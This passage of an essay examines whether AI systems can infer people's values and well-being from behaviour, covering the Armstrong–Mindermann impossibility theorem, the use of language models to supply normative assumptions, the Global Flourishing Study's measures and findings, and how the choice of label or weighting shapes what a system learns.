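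Ng and Russell found that even if a person never makes mistakes, a large set of reward functions fits their behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. One trivial example assigns zero to every outcome, so anything the nurse does maximises her reward. Another gives her a point for doing whatever she in fact does. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that a version of this second function fits the standard noisy model exactly as well as the true one.

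The copycat reward predicts wrongly when circumstances change. Suppose the nurse stays at home on her free evenings only because the last bus leaves before rehearsal ends. Her true reward function and a copycat that favours staying at home both predict that she will stay in. If the bus company adds a later bus, the true function predicts that she will go to rehearsal, while the copycat still predicts that she will stay in. An assistant that had learned the copycat would therefore not tell her about the new bus.

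The new timetable also suggests a solution, which is to watch the same person in different circumstances. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to recover her reward function, up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. But their proof assumes we already know how she turns her rewards into choices.

### The separation theorem

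Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person with three mathematical objects. Her policy, π, specifies what she would do in every possible situation. Her reward function, R, specifies how much she values each outcome. Her planner, p, is the rule that turns her values into behaviour, and it includes all her biases, false beliefs and lapses of attention. Together these give

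π = p(R)

Armstrong and Mindermann then consider the easiest case for the machine, in which it has π in full. It can predict everything she would do, so watching her would give it no new information. They ask whether it can now work out R.

A machine can't learn what a person values from behaviour alone, because behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function. For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p turns R into π. One such planner ignores R and always produces π. Similarly, someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12 can't say what either of them is.

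Scientists face this kind of problem all the time, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and they usually deal with it by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

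1. Anyone who has a planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can compute π by applying one to the other. So no explanation that fits can be much simpler than π itself.
2. Starting from π, a few extra lines of code produce explanations that fit but are absurd. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward with the copycat reward.
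3. These absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation could be.
4. Take any sensible explanation and reverse both parts, so that the person wants the opposite of what we thought and pursues it in exactly the wrong way. The two reversals cancel out, the behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by little more than two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would include thousands of facts like this. They offer this argument about complexity as a conjecture, but even if it is false, the reversed explanation in step 4 remains.

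The argument depends somewhat on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the correct explanation, but they would already have to know which explanation is correct.

### A smoker's three explanations

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A system could predict her smoking accurately without learning what she values. Suppose each cigarette brings some pleasure now and some harm to her health nine years later, and that not smoking is worth zero. The table gives three explanations for her smoking, with invented numbers.

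| Explanation | Pleasure now | Harm in nine years | How she decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She plans rationally and values smoking | +20 | −15 | 20 − 15 = +5; takes the higher score | Smokes |
| She is short-sighted and values health | +2 | −15 | 2 − 15/10 = +0.5; takes the higher score | Smokes |
| She gets everything backwards | −20 | +15 | −20 + 15 = −5; takes the lower score | Smokes |

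The second row uses hyperbolic discounting, a common model of impatience in which people divide the value of something t years away by 1 + t. This model also explains why she keeps planning to quit. When she considers smoking a cigarette a year from now, the pleasure is one year away and the harm is ten years away, so the score is 2/2 − 15/11, or about −0.4. She plans to quit before then, but when the day comes the score is +0.5 again and she smokes.

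A helper needs to know which explanation is true. If the first is true, the woman is getting what she wants and the helper should leave her alone. If the second is true, each cigarette harms her far more than it benefits her, and she might be grateful for help with quitting.

More evidence about her behaviour does not settle the matter by itself. If she paid a friend to lock her cigarettes away, that would fit the second row much better than the first. But someone could still defend the first by adding that she also enjoys paying friends to lock things up. We rightly reject this as silly because we already have a good idea of what people enjoy.

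Russell made a similar complaint about the theorem itself. He argued that it would be ridiculous to suggest that the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, was trying to lose and failed. Armstrong recounts this objection in *large language models can provide normative assumptions* and agrees about Kasparov. But he adds that he has tried to lose to his young daughter at chess and failed, because she didn't see the trick he had left open for her. To tell the two cases apart, an observer has to know things the moves don't show, such as that players want prize money and that fathers sometimes try to let their children win.

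### Assuming something about error

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that inferring people's values from their choices requires normative assumptions about what people plausibly value or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, but the two think a few might be enough to infer the rest from data.

Evans and colleagues tried to infer people's preferences from their choices while allowing for impatience and false beliefs. In their example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. In a later test, she chooses doughnuts twice and the café once. A system that assumes only random error infers that she prefers doughnuts. Their system, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. They also asked 120 people to explain such journeys, and the highest-rated explanations involved giving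 in to temptation or avoiding it.

This assumption implies that Alice's distant plans reflect what she values better than her choices in the moment do. It doesn't bring in an objective list, since the system contains nothing about vegetables or health being good for people. But suppose the nurse plans to spend every free evening studying, and goes out instead when a friend rings. The same system could infer that she prefers studying and that seeing her friend is a temptation. A list theorist might think those evenings with her friend were the best part of her month. Which side of the conflict we call temptation depends partly on what we already think is good for people.

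In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) prefer resource rationality, the more general assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. Habits, for example, save them the trouble of planning. The assumption rules out the smoker who gets everything backwards, since carefully choosing the worst option is not a good use of effort. It also gives more weight to decisions that follow longer deliberation, so a considered resolution to quit would count for more than a cigarette lit on a tea break. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid the problem that simplicity couldn't solve. Armstrong and Mindermann doubted a related idea, that biases are good solutions to our ancestors' problems, because it assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't need that assumption, but they do need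 to assume that people's deliberate choices, including the grass-counter's, show what they care about.

### Results from 2026

Several recent papers work out exactly how much an observer can learn under particular assumptions. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from how they turn out. In one version she has a fixed bias: she notices a good outcome with probability u and mistakes a bad one for a good one with probability v. If an option really turns out well with probability μ, it will seem to her to turn out well with probability

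ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose 80 per cent of choir evenings are good, but the nurse is so low that she registers only half of the good ones (u = 0.5), though she never mistakes a bad one for good (v = 0). She then registers 40 per cent of evenings as good (ν = 0.4) and will behave exactly like a cheerful woman whose choir is good only 40 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that nobody who sees only her choices can do better than a coin toss at telling which woman she is, however long they watch. The difference matters because the nurse may need treatment for depression, while the cheerful woman needs a better choir.

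Biechy and colleagues get a more encouraging result for confirmation bias, in which people discount disappointments that conflict with what they already expect. An observer can make an option fail several times in a row and see whether the user gives up on it, as an unbiased user will, or keeps going back. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to separate the two types quite reliably. Biechy and colleagues say that the test would be far too disruptive for real users and that fabricating outcomes "should be strictly prohibited". It can also fail completely for a fixed bias like the nurse's.

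Other results recover more by making stronger assumptions. According to Rawat and Rust, economists have inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about where to serve by assuming that the players want to win. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) assumes that gathering information takes effort and that people gather a sensible amount. In the simplest case, it shows that once an economist has established what people value, she can also recover their beliefs, even mistaken ones. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study someone who makes mistakes at first but improves with practice. They prove that an observer can learn this person's preferences in some settings, but that no method can guarantee this in others.

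These results are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because in each positive case the researchers specify in advance either the person's goal or the form her mistakes take. The goal is easy to specify in tennis, but nobody has an equally good account of what the nurse is trying to achieve with her life.

### Asking people, and asking language models

In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, speech is a kind of behaviour, so asking the smoker whether she wants to quit raises the same problem as watching her smoke. She might say she wants to quit because it is true, or because people disapprove of any other answer. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values and rationality change with the order of the questions, and sometimes after a single argument.

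This is a good reason not to treat what she says as infallible, but it would be strange to ignore it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, discusses the human judgements that companies use to train language models, and distinguishes treating them as evidence about some independent fact from treating them as having authority, which means the system should follow them because the people who made them are entitled to decide. If the smoker has authority over whether to quit, an assistant can help her as soon as she asks, without first inferring her reward function. But knowing what she has decided doesn't show the assistant whether quitting is good for her.

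Another possibility is to examine people's thoughts as well as their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that is very probably better than his. She might call his bet because she wants his money and has calculated the odds. Or she might want to flatter him by letting him win, and call because his confident manner convinces her that he has the better hand. The two motives lead to the same move but involve different calculations, so someone who could read her thoughts could tell them apart. To do so, they would still need to know which patterns in her brain stand for money and which for Bob.

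Armstrong later suggested that language models can supply the missing assumptions, because they are trained on so much writing in which people explain one another's behaviour. He told GPT-3, a model that is now very old, that Kasparov had made a poor move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. It answered that he definitely did. When Armstrong changed the opponent to Kasparov's young daughter, it answered that Kasparov probably cared more about encouraging her.

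These are sensible answers, and current models would presumably do at least as well on harder cases. For practical purposes, this is the best reply to the theorem. But when a commenter repeated the test, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback gave similar answers, while the original version gave creative but unhelpful ones. So some of the useful assumptions, or at least the habit of applying them, may have come from the people OpenAI hired to rate answers and the instructions it gave them.

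Knowing what people prefer is also different from knowing when their preferences are mistaken. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would choose for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This may be because the model's answers resemble an average of many people's answers, which usually predicts an individual's choice better than one stranger's answer does. If most Americans overrate income, a model like this will probably overrate it too.

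A language model therefore starts with a rough list of goods, implicit in what people write about good and bad choices. If the model is then used to infer from people's choices that friendship is good for them, the result provides little independent confirmation of what was already in its training text.

### Preferences as evidence of well-being

Suppose a machine found out what someone wants. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that satisfying her preferences would not constitute her well-being, even if they were rational and informed. But he and Michael McPherson hold that her preferences could still be good, though fallible, evidence of her well-being if she is concerned with her own interests and is a reasonably good judge of what will serve them.

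A simple way to measure this evidence is to compare how likely she is to choose A if A is better for her with how likely she is to choose A if B is better:

P(chooses A | A is better for her) / P(chooses A | B is better for her)

Someone who has slept on two mattresses for a month each might pick the one that is better for her 90 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.1 = 9, so her choice multiplies by nine the odds that the mattress she picked is better for her. If a smoker would light up whether or not smoking was good for her, the ratio is 1, and her choice is no evidence that smoking is good for her.

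Hausman's conditions hold best for familiar choices that mainly affect the chooser and have results she sees quickly. They fail for the mother who would give up everything to cure her child, because her choice isn't about her own interests. They are doubtful for a nurse choosing between a choir and an art course when she has tried neither, and for people who have adapted to deprivation. Choices about friends, careers and religion matter most to how a life goes, but people rarely make them and can't compare the results with the life they didn't choose.

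Sarch (2015) objects that more work is needed to show that even self-interested preferences are reliable enough. The obvious test would be to compare people's preferences with an independent measure of how well their lives go, but any such measure depends on a theory of well-being. Economists could still check cases where all the theories agree, such as whether people choose the treatment that leaves them in less pain. If preferences proved reliable in those cases, that would be some reason to trust them elsewhere, though not a very strong one, because pain gives unusually quick and clear feedback.

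In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, Hausman's conditions are normative assumptions. The condition that someone is a good judge of her own interests is an assumption about her planner, and the condition that she is self-interested is an assumption about her reward function. Both are modest and often true, and neither requires anyone to have a list first. But they tell us only which option is better for her, not what makes it better. If the nurse chooses the choir, she may be after friends, music or a reason to leave the house.

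### What a preference leaves out

Gabriel's objections to following preferences mostly concern people who want things that are bad for them or others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences would be inadequate even if no one wanted such things, because a preference only ranks two options. That ranking could reflect what someone tends to choose, what she likes more or what she judges better overall, and it doesn't include her reasons.

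Thick concepts such as beauty, humour and health describe something and evaluate it at the same time, whereas thin ones such as "better" only evaluate. People use thick concepts to construct their preferences. For example, we can't tell from a nurse's preference for choir over television whether she would also like a singing app that she could use alone. If we also know that she goes to choir for the company, we can infer that she probably wouldn't.

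Standard reward functions also make it hard to express the value of something that extends over time, because they give a number to each moment and add the numbers up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give keeping a promise as an example. Friendship seems similar. An awkward hour at a friend's hospital bed may matter because of the twenty years before it. Engineers can include the whole history in the description of each moment, but then they have to decide which parts of the history matter.

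Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages: a person evaluates the options by several standards, combines those evaluations as far as she can, and then decides. A nurse might judge that going to choir practice would be good for company but bad for sleep, be unsure which matters more, and go anyway. A single utility function would represent only her choice to go, and would imply that she had a definite exchange rate between company and sleep.

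This is much closer to how an objective list works, and it gives a machine a better idea of what to look for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people's decisions alone contain enough information for a machine to learn thick concepts. They suggest that language models could supply approximate meanings for these concepts within a more structured model of human thought. Language models were much weaker when they wrote this in 2024, and the case for using them has grown since.

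But learning a thick concept means learning an evaluation that may be wrong. A model trained mainly on Victorian novels would learn to use "chaste" and "ladylike" correctly, including the approval those words expressed. It could then identify chaste women very accurately and still be wrong that chastity made their lives go better. Friendship may well deserve the approval that the word "friendship" expresses, but a machine can't learn that from how people use the word.

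## Long-term studies of how lives go

At best, a person's choice shows what she expected to be good for her. Researchers who question the same people year after year can find out what happened next, such as whether a nurse who joined a choir still had friends there three years later, and how well her life was going by then. To measure how well her life was going, they need a way to score it.

### VanderWeele's twelve questions

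Most studies in medicine and economics measure something narrow, such as one disease or a person's income. *On the promotion of human flourishing* (VanderWeele, 2017) proposed a broader score. VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, thinks even life satisfaction is too narrow, because someone could be satisfied with her life while being depraved, friendless or dependent on drugs. For his score, people answer two questions in each of six domains on a scale from 0 to 10.

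| Domain | What the two questions ask |
|---|---|
| Happiness and life satisfaction | How satisfied you are with life as a whole; how happy you usually feel |
| Mental and physical health | How you rate your physical health; how you rate your mental health |
| Meaning and purpose | Whether the things you do are worthwhile; whether you understand your purpose in life |
| Character and virtue | Whether you always act to promote good; whether you can always give up some happiness now for more later |
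| Close relationships | Whether you are content with your friendships and relationships; whether they are as satisfying as you want |
| Financial and material stability | How often you worry about monthly expenses; how often you worry about safety, food or housing |

VanderWeele chose the first five domains because people generally see each of them as an end in itself and nearly everyone wants it. People mostly want money as a means to other things, but he includes financial stability in a longer version of the score because he thinks a flourishing life should be likely to continue. The short version adds up ten answers, for a maximum of 100, and the long version adds up all twelve. Every answer counts equally because he sees no clear way to weight the domains, and he offers the sum as a stopgap.

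VanderWeele's requirement that nearly everyone wants a good is close to the first of Reichlin's five conditions. List theorists care more about the requirement that the good be an end in itself, but VanderWeele applies it by asking what people generally think, so it wouldn't catch a mistake that everyone shares. It is also unclear why he leaves out knowledge, which many people value for its own sake, and mentions the arts only as a possible route to flourishing. He doesn't claim that his domains are complete, and says a religious person would almost certainly add communion with God.

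The wording of the questions may matter more than these omissions. Both relationship questions ask how content people are, so a hermit who is perfectly content to have no friends could score 20 out of 20, as could Kagan's businessman, whose family and colleagues are deceiving him. VanderWeele wanted to measure more than how people feel about their lives, but these questions measure only that. The character questions favor people who think well of themselves, so a conscientious person who remembers her failings might score lower than a smug one. VanderWeele wrote the two character questions himself because he found almost nothing suitable in earlier research, and he concedes that they are only partly adequate.

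### The Global Flourishing Study

The largest study to use this score began most of its data collection in 2023. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports first-wave results from 202,898 people, with samples ranging from 1,473 in Turkey to 38,312 in the United States. Mainland China joined in the second wave, so the study now covers 22 countries and Hong Kong. The researchers designed each sample to represent its country, and they ask the same people the same questions every year. By August 2026 they had completed three waves and started a fourth.

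Each person's score is the average of their twelve answers, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the first wave, Indonesia had the highest average (8.10) and Japan the lowest (5.89). Married people scored higher than divorced people, people with jobs higher than unemployed people, and regular worshippers higher than people who never attend services. These patterns appeared almost everywhere, but the size of the differences varied greatly.

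| Comparison | Averages across countries | Largest difference | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married and divorced | 7.34 and 6.85 | Israel, 0.92 | Argentina, 0.10 |
| Employed and unemployed | 7.20 and 6.51 | United States, 1.50 | Kenya, 0.09 |
| Services more than weekly and never | 7.67 and 6.86 | Hong Kong, 2.33 | India, 0.15 |

Other patterns reversed in some countries. Married people scored higher than single people in most countries, but lower in India and Tanzania. People with more education usually scored higher, except in Australia and Hong Kong. A system that learned only the averages across countries would mislead people in several of them.

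Earlier studies, mostly of life satisfaction, had found a U shape, with people least satisfied in middle age. In the new data, the average score was flat at about 7.0 from age 18 to 49 and then rose, reaching 7.36 among people over 80, which surprised the researchers. VanderWeele and colleagues think young people are doing worse than they used to. Today's young adults may recover as they get older, or they may stay low or decline further in middle age, and only later waves can show which. The overall score also combines opposite trends, because physical health got worse with age while gratitude, forgiveness and a sense of purpose increased.

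The relationship between wealth and flourishing depends on whether we compare countries or people within a country. VanderWeele said in a December interview with Laine Perfas (2026), *The things that money can’t buy*, that people in richer countries tend to rate their lives and finances higher, but report less meaning, worse relationships and less concern for others than people in middle-income countries. Within a country, financially secure people report more meaning. For example, insecure and secure people might rate the meaning in their lives 7 and 8 in a poorer country, but 5 and 6 in a richer one. Secure people would then report more meaning than insecure people in both countries, even though the richer country has lower ratings overall. An assistant advising a nurse about money should use the comparison between people in her own country, because she can't choose between national averages.

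VanderWeele told Laine Perfas that, in the newest results, hope, gratitude, good relationships and the freedom to pursue what matters had positive effects around the world, with the largest in more developed countries. He suggested that countries such as Indonesia and the Philippines do well because they have kept a strong community life, and that Japan and Turkey may have lost theirs by industrialising quickly. He described some of this as speculation, and it is hard to treat it as more than that with so few countries.

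Comparisons between countries are the weakest part of the study. People may understand a question differently in different languages or use the scale differently. Japan also scored low on yes-or-no measures, so a habit of choosing middling numbers doesn't fully explain its low scores. But Gallup, which collects the data, relied more on telephone interviews in poorer countries, where internet access is less reliable, and people may give rosier answers to an interviewer than on a web page. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study*, agree that this probably affects the results and say it is hard to correct. It matters less for changes over time, because each person answers by the same method every year.

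### From correlation to cause

A single survey can't show whether marriage makes people happy, because happy people are also more likely to marry. Similarly, VanderWeele points out that going to church may protect people from depression, but people who become depressed often stop going. The researchers therefore call the comparisons by marriage, work and worship purely descriptive.

To get some evidence about causes from the first wave, researchers asked adults about their lives at around age 12, because a high adult score can't have caused a happy childhood. They then estimated how much each childhood experience predicted the adult score with the others held constant.

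| Childhood experience | Difference in adult score |
|---|---|
| Excellent health, compared with good | +0.46 |
| Poor health, compared with good | −0.34 |
| Abuse | −0.34 |
| Weekly religious services, compared with none | +0.27 |
| Family found it very difficult to get by, compared with getting by | −0.27 |
| Feeling like an outsider | −0.26 |
| Good relationship with mother | +0.18 |
| Good relationship with father | +0.12 |

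Something the researchers didn't measure might explain these differences. An alcoholic parent, for example, could both make abuse more likely and harm a child in other ways. To judge how serious this problem is, the researchers calculated an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole association. If the apparent risk ratio is RR, then

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

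For abuse, E is 1.74, based on a risk ratio of about 1.22. So having an alcoholic parent could explain the whole association if, after adjusting for everything the researchers measured, it were 1.74 times as common among abused children and also made a poor adult score 1.74 times as likely. If it were three times as common among abused children, it would only need to make a poor score about 1.4 times as likely. VanderWeele and colleagues call some of these associations moderately robust. That seems fair for abuse, but an unmeasured factor this strong could plausibly exist.

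Adults who are miserable now may also recall a worse childhood than they had. The researchers reply that to explain their results, present mood would have to distort memory at least as strongly as the associations they observed. This is only mildly reassuring, because the largest difference in the table is less than half a point on a ten-point scale.

Later waves provide better evidence, because nobody has to remember anything. In simplified form, the researchers use the first two waves to estimate

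Y₂ = a + bX₁ + cY₁ + dZ₁ + error

Y is the outcome, such as the flourishing score; X is the possible cause, such as having friends to rely on; and Z is everything else the researchers adjust for, such as age, health and income. The subscripts are wave numbers. By including Y₁, the researchers compare people who were flourishing equally in 2023, so b doesn't simply reflect flourishing people attracting friends.

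This also removes part of the effect they want to measure. If a woman has had close friends for twenty years, most of the benefit is already in her 2023 score. With three waves, the researchers can instead study how changes in X between the first two waves relate to outcomes in the third. They could compare two equally lonely night workers, one of whom found friends in 2024, and see how both were doing in 2025. According to VanderWeele and colleagues, this design gives stronger evidence about causes. It can still mislead if the worker who found friends had also moved to the day shift, since the new hours might explain both the friends and the higher score.

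*Longitudinal Analyses in the Global Flourishing Study* gives results from the first two waves. Among the strongest predictors of flourishing a year later were hope, social support, showing love and care, marriage, attending religious services, financial security and the freedom to pursue what is most important. Loneliness, pain and health problems were also predictors. Doing well in any one of the six domains predicted doing well in the others. These results support advice to address loneliness, but the effects varied considerably between countries, and one year is a short period over which to study friendship.

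Only about six in ten people from the first wave answered the second. If people whose lives were going badly were more likely to drop out, the remaining sample would look healthier than the original group really was. The researchers estimate missing answers from what they know about each person, and 14,802 people who missed the second wave came back for the third. Both help, but no method can fully recover the answers of people who left for reasons nobody recorded.

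### Predicting satisfaction by machine

The Global Flourishing Study mostly uses regression, which gives each predictor a fixed weight and adds the results. *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning* (2022), by Ekaterina Oparina, Caspar Kaiser and colleagues, examined whether machine learning could better predict how people rate their lives. The data came from surveys of more than a million people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and included their income, health, age, education and family circumstances.

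Their most flexible methods build decision trees. A tree divides people by a series of questions, such as whether they are in good health and then whether their income is above some level, and predicts each person's rating as the average for their final group. A random forest averages many trees, each built from a different random part of the data. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. Unlike a simple regression, trees can detect that money matters more to some people than to others without a researcher specifying it.

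To compare methods fairly, researchers test them on people whose answers they held back during training. A common measure is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

Oparina and colleagues found that machine learning predicted better than ordinary regression. The gain was small on a scale where always guessing the average scores 0 and always being right scores 1, but it was substantial compared with what a major predictor like health contributes. Using far more survey questions helped much more, roughly doubling the predictive power of both methods. The strongest predictors were material conditions, health and meaningful social relationships, which economists and psychologists had already identified without machine learning.

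*Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (2025) uses survey data from 2010 to 2018 to estimate an upper limit on how well anyone could predict people's wellbeing ratings from surveys. It also examines particular relationships, including whether the benefit of income levels off and whether satisfaction follows a U shape with age. Such results need regular updating. The Global Flourishing Study finds that many young adults are not doing well now, but a system that had learned the earlier pattern would expect them to be.

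Later work has focused more on following people over time than on the choice of algorithm, and some researchers now ask language models to predict life satisfaction directly. Predictions for one person will probably stay rough. In the childhood results, abuse lowers the adult score by 0.34 points, while scores within most countries have a standard deviation of around 1.5. About 14 per cent of respondents reported abuse, so this difference accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation between people. Although abuse can be terrible for a child, knowing whether it happened is little help in judging which of two adults is flourishing more.

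### What the label decides

Even a system that predicted perfectly would learn only what its label records. Researchers at the University of Oxford, for example, study how to build well-being into algorithms. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *Annual Report 26* explains that they focus mainly on measures of how people feel about their lives. An algorithm trained on those measures would learn what causes those feelings.

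Imagine that a system finds this rule for night workers, with invented numbers:

life satisfaction = 4 + 0.4 × (steps up in income) + 0.3 × (new close friends)

A nurse could spend her free evenings either on an extra shift, which would move her up one income step, or in a choir, where she would make one close friend. The system would recommend the shift, because it would raise her satisfaction by 0.4 and the friend would raise it by 0.3. If friendship is good for her in itself, the friend may be worth more than 0.3 suggests, since that number includes only the effect on her satisfaction. The extra money has no such additional value, because it is good for her only through what it brings. If a new friend left her as satisfied as before, the system would give the friendship no value.

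Using the flourishing score as the label doesn't solve this problem. The score is the average of twelve answers, so someone who rates herself one point higher on both relationship questions gains about 0.17 points, even if nothing else in her life changes. No data could have shown otherwise, because this follows from VanderWeele's decision to include relationships. Researchers can use the survey to learn what makes people more content with their relationships, and whether that contentment improves their health or sense of purpose. But if a system used this score to conclude that relationships are part of flourishing, it would only be repeating what its designers had assumed.

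The treatment of money shows how much such decisions affect the rankings. VanderWeele and colleagues take no position on whether financial security is part of well-being or only a cause of it, so they calculate the score with and without it. Without it, Poland ranks eighth of the 22 places in the first wave, Brazil ninth and India twelfth. With it, Poland rises to fifth, while Brazil falls to fifteenth and India to nineteenth.

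The choice of label can even change whether something appears harmful. People who suffered abuse as children had lower flourishing scores but were more likely to volunteer, give to charity and help strangers. In many countries they also reported more experiences of beauty. A system trained only to predict generosity would therefore treat childhood abuse as a good sign. We know that this doesn't justify harming a child because our idea of what is good for children includes more than the label does.

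Even two questions about life as a whole can give different labels. Cantril's ladder asks people to place themselves between the worst and best possible lives for them, whereas a satisfaction question asks how satisfied they are. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder* gives people who already accept the flourishing score as the standard a reason to prefer the satisfaction question. The correlation can't show that the standard is correct, and the score's twelve questions include life satisfaction, which would raise the correlation unless researchers removed that question.

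### Why prediction cannot settle the list

Income and friendship both predict satisfaction well, yet almost nobody thinks income is good in itself, and many people think friendship is. The survey results are just as likely if friendship is only a very effective cause of good feelings as if it is a constituent of flourishing, so the likelihood ratio is 1:

P(survey results | friendship is a constituent) / P(survey results | friendship is only a cause) = 1

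More respondents wouldn't change this ratio.

Adjusting for what friendship and income lead to would not settle whether friendship, unlike income, is good in itself. If income stopped predicting satisfaction once researchers had accounted for housing, health and freedom from worry, that would suggest that people benefit from money only through those things. The fourth wave of the Global Flourishing Study, due in 2027, could support this kind of analysis. But friendship might also stop predicting satisfaction once researchers had accounted for comfort, fun and practical help. That would explain how friends make people satisfied, and a list theorist could accept it without changing her list, because she never claimed that friendship is good only because it makes people satisfied.

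Another idea is to group people's answers statistically and treat each group as one of the goods. Economist David Blanchflower suspects that many well-being questions measure basically the same thing, and asks why two or three of them wouldn't be enough. VanderWeele and colleagues disagree, because the answers follow different patterns. For example, people in richer countries tend to rate their lives higher but report less meaning, and some people report both depressive symptoms and high life satisfaction. VanderWeele and colleagues have the better case on the statistical question, because a single number would have hidden these differences.

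But differences in pattern don't show that each variable is a separate constituent of flourishing. Rent and sleep have different causes too, and a survey could distinguish them without showing that either is good in itself. *The psychometric network of individual flourishing* maps how the twelve answers relate to each other across 22 countries. The relationships were mostly positive, but their strength varied a lot, especially between happiness, life satisfaction and mental health. If these relationships determined what belongs on the list, happiness and mental health might count as one good in some countries and two in others.

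*Patterns of National Flourishing* groups countries by nine measures, including happiness, autonomy and gratitude, partly with a method called k-means. The program starts with a chosen number of central points, assigns each country to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its countries, and repeats until the groups stop changing. This is a sensible way to find countries with similar strengths. The same method could group questions instead of countries, but it would group whatever questions it was given, whether or not they concerned part of flourishing. Answers about cars, dishwashers and foreign holidays would probably form a cluster because richer people have more of all three. A question about knowledge might fit into no cluster, even if knowledge is good for people.

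### Alexandrova on values in science

If no survey can justify the list, research on flourishing may seem unscientific. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova addresses this worry in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018). She defines a "mixed claim" as an empirical claim in which at least one variable depends on a value judgement. "Unemployment reduces flourishing" is a mixed claim because researchers must decide what counts as flourishing before they can test it.

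Researchers could avoid value judgements by saying only that unemployment lowers people's scores on twelve questions, but that finding matters to a government or a nurse only if a higher score means a better life. Alexandrova argues that scientists should keep mixed claims while guarding against two dangers, failing to notice the value judgements they are making and imposing those judgements on people who don't share them. She recommends that they state the judgements openly, check whether the results survive reasonable disagreement about them, and consult the people concerned if the results don't survive.

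By this standard, the Global Flourishing Study does fairly well. VanderWeele states his reasons for choosing the domains, and readers can compare the results with and without money. Most comparisons between groups of people, such as the married and the divorced, come out much the same either way, so readers can use them without settling the dispute about money. The rankings of countries do change depending on whether money is included. More than 150 scholars from different cultures commented on the questionnaire, though the team accepts that Western perspectives still shaped it. Under Alexandrova's approach, the people whose lives the score describes would also have a say. Night workers, for example, might reasonably ask why there is no question about sleep.

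Religion is a harder test because attending services is one of the most consistent predictors of flourishing in the study, and the study's funders include the Templeton Religion Trust. The researchers registered their analyses in advance and have made the data available, which is the right response because critics can check the results without trusting the team. For instance, a critic who thinks the character questions favour religious people can drop them and see whether the association remains.

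Objectivity in Alexandrova's sense depends on how researchers handle their value judgements, not on whether those judgements are true. A fair process can help keep one group's prejudices out of the score, but it can't keep out errors that everyone shares. Engineers who train an assistant on such a score can at least follow the same procedure, by publishing the list they used and checking which advice changes when someone with a different list chooses the label.

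## Weighing the goods and the cost of leaving one out

People who agree on a list of goods can still disagree about how much each one counts. Fletcher assigns no weights to his six goods and mentions two possibilities without choosing between them. The goods might contribute equally, so that some degree of any one is enough for a good life, or some might be necessary, so that no amount of the others can make up for their absence. An assistant can't leave this question open if it has to recommend either joining a choir or getting more sleep.

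### Three ways to average

Suppose a system scores lives from 0 to 10 on health and friendship, and has to say which of two lives is better.

| Method | Health 9, friendship 1 | Health 5, friendship 5 | Better life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (9 + 1)/2 = 5 | (5 + 5)/2 = 5 | Neither |
| Geometric mean | √(9 × 1) = 3 | √(5 × 5) = 5 | The balanced one |
| Weighted average, 70% on health | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6 | 5 | The healthy, lonely one |

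The facts about the two people are the same in every row. With a plain average, a point of health always makes up for a point of friendship. A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, which penalises lopsided lives. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, a test of language models, uses it for that reason. It suits someone who thinks friendship is necessary for a good life. But it gives a total of zero to any life that scores zero on one good, so a healthy, contented hermit with a zero for friendship would score no better than someone with nothing at all.

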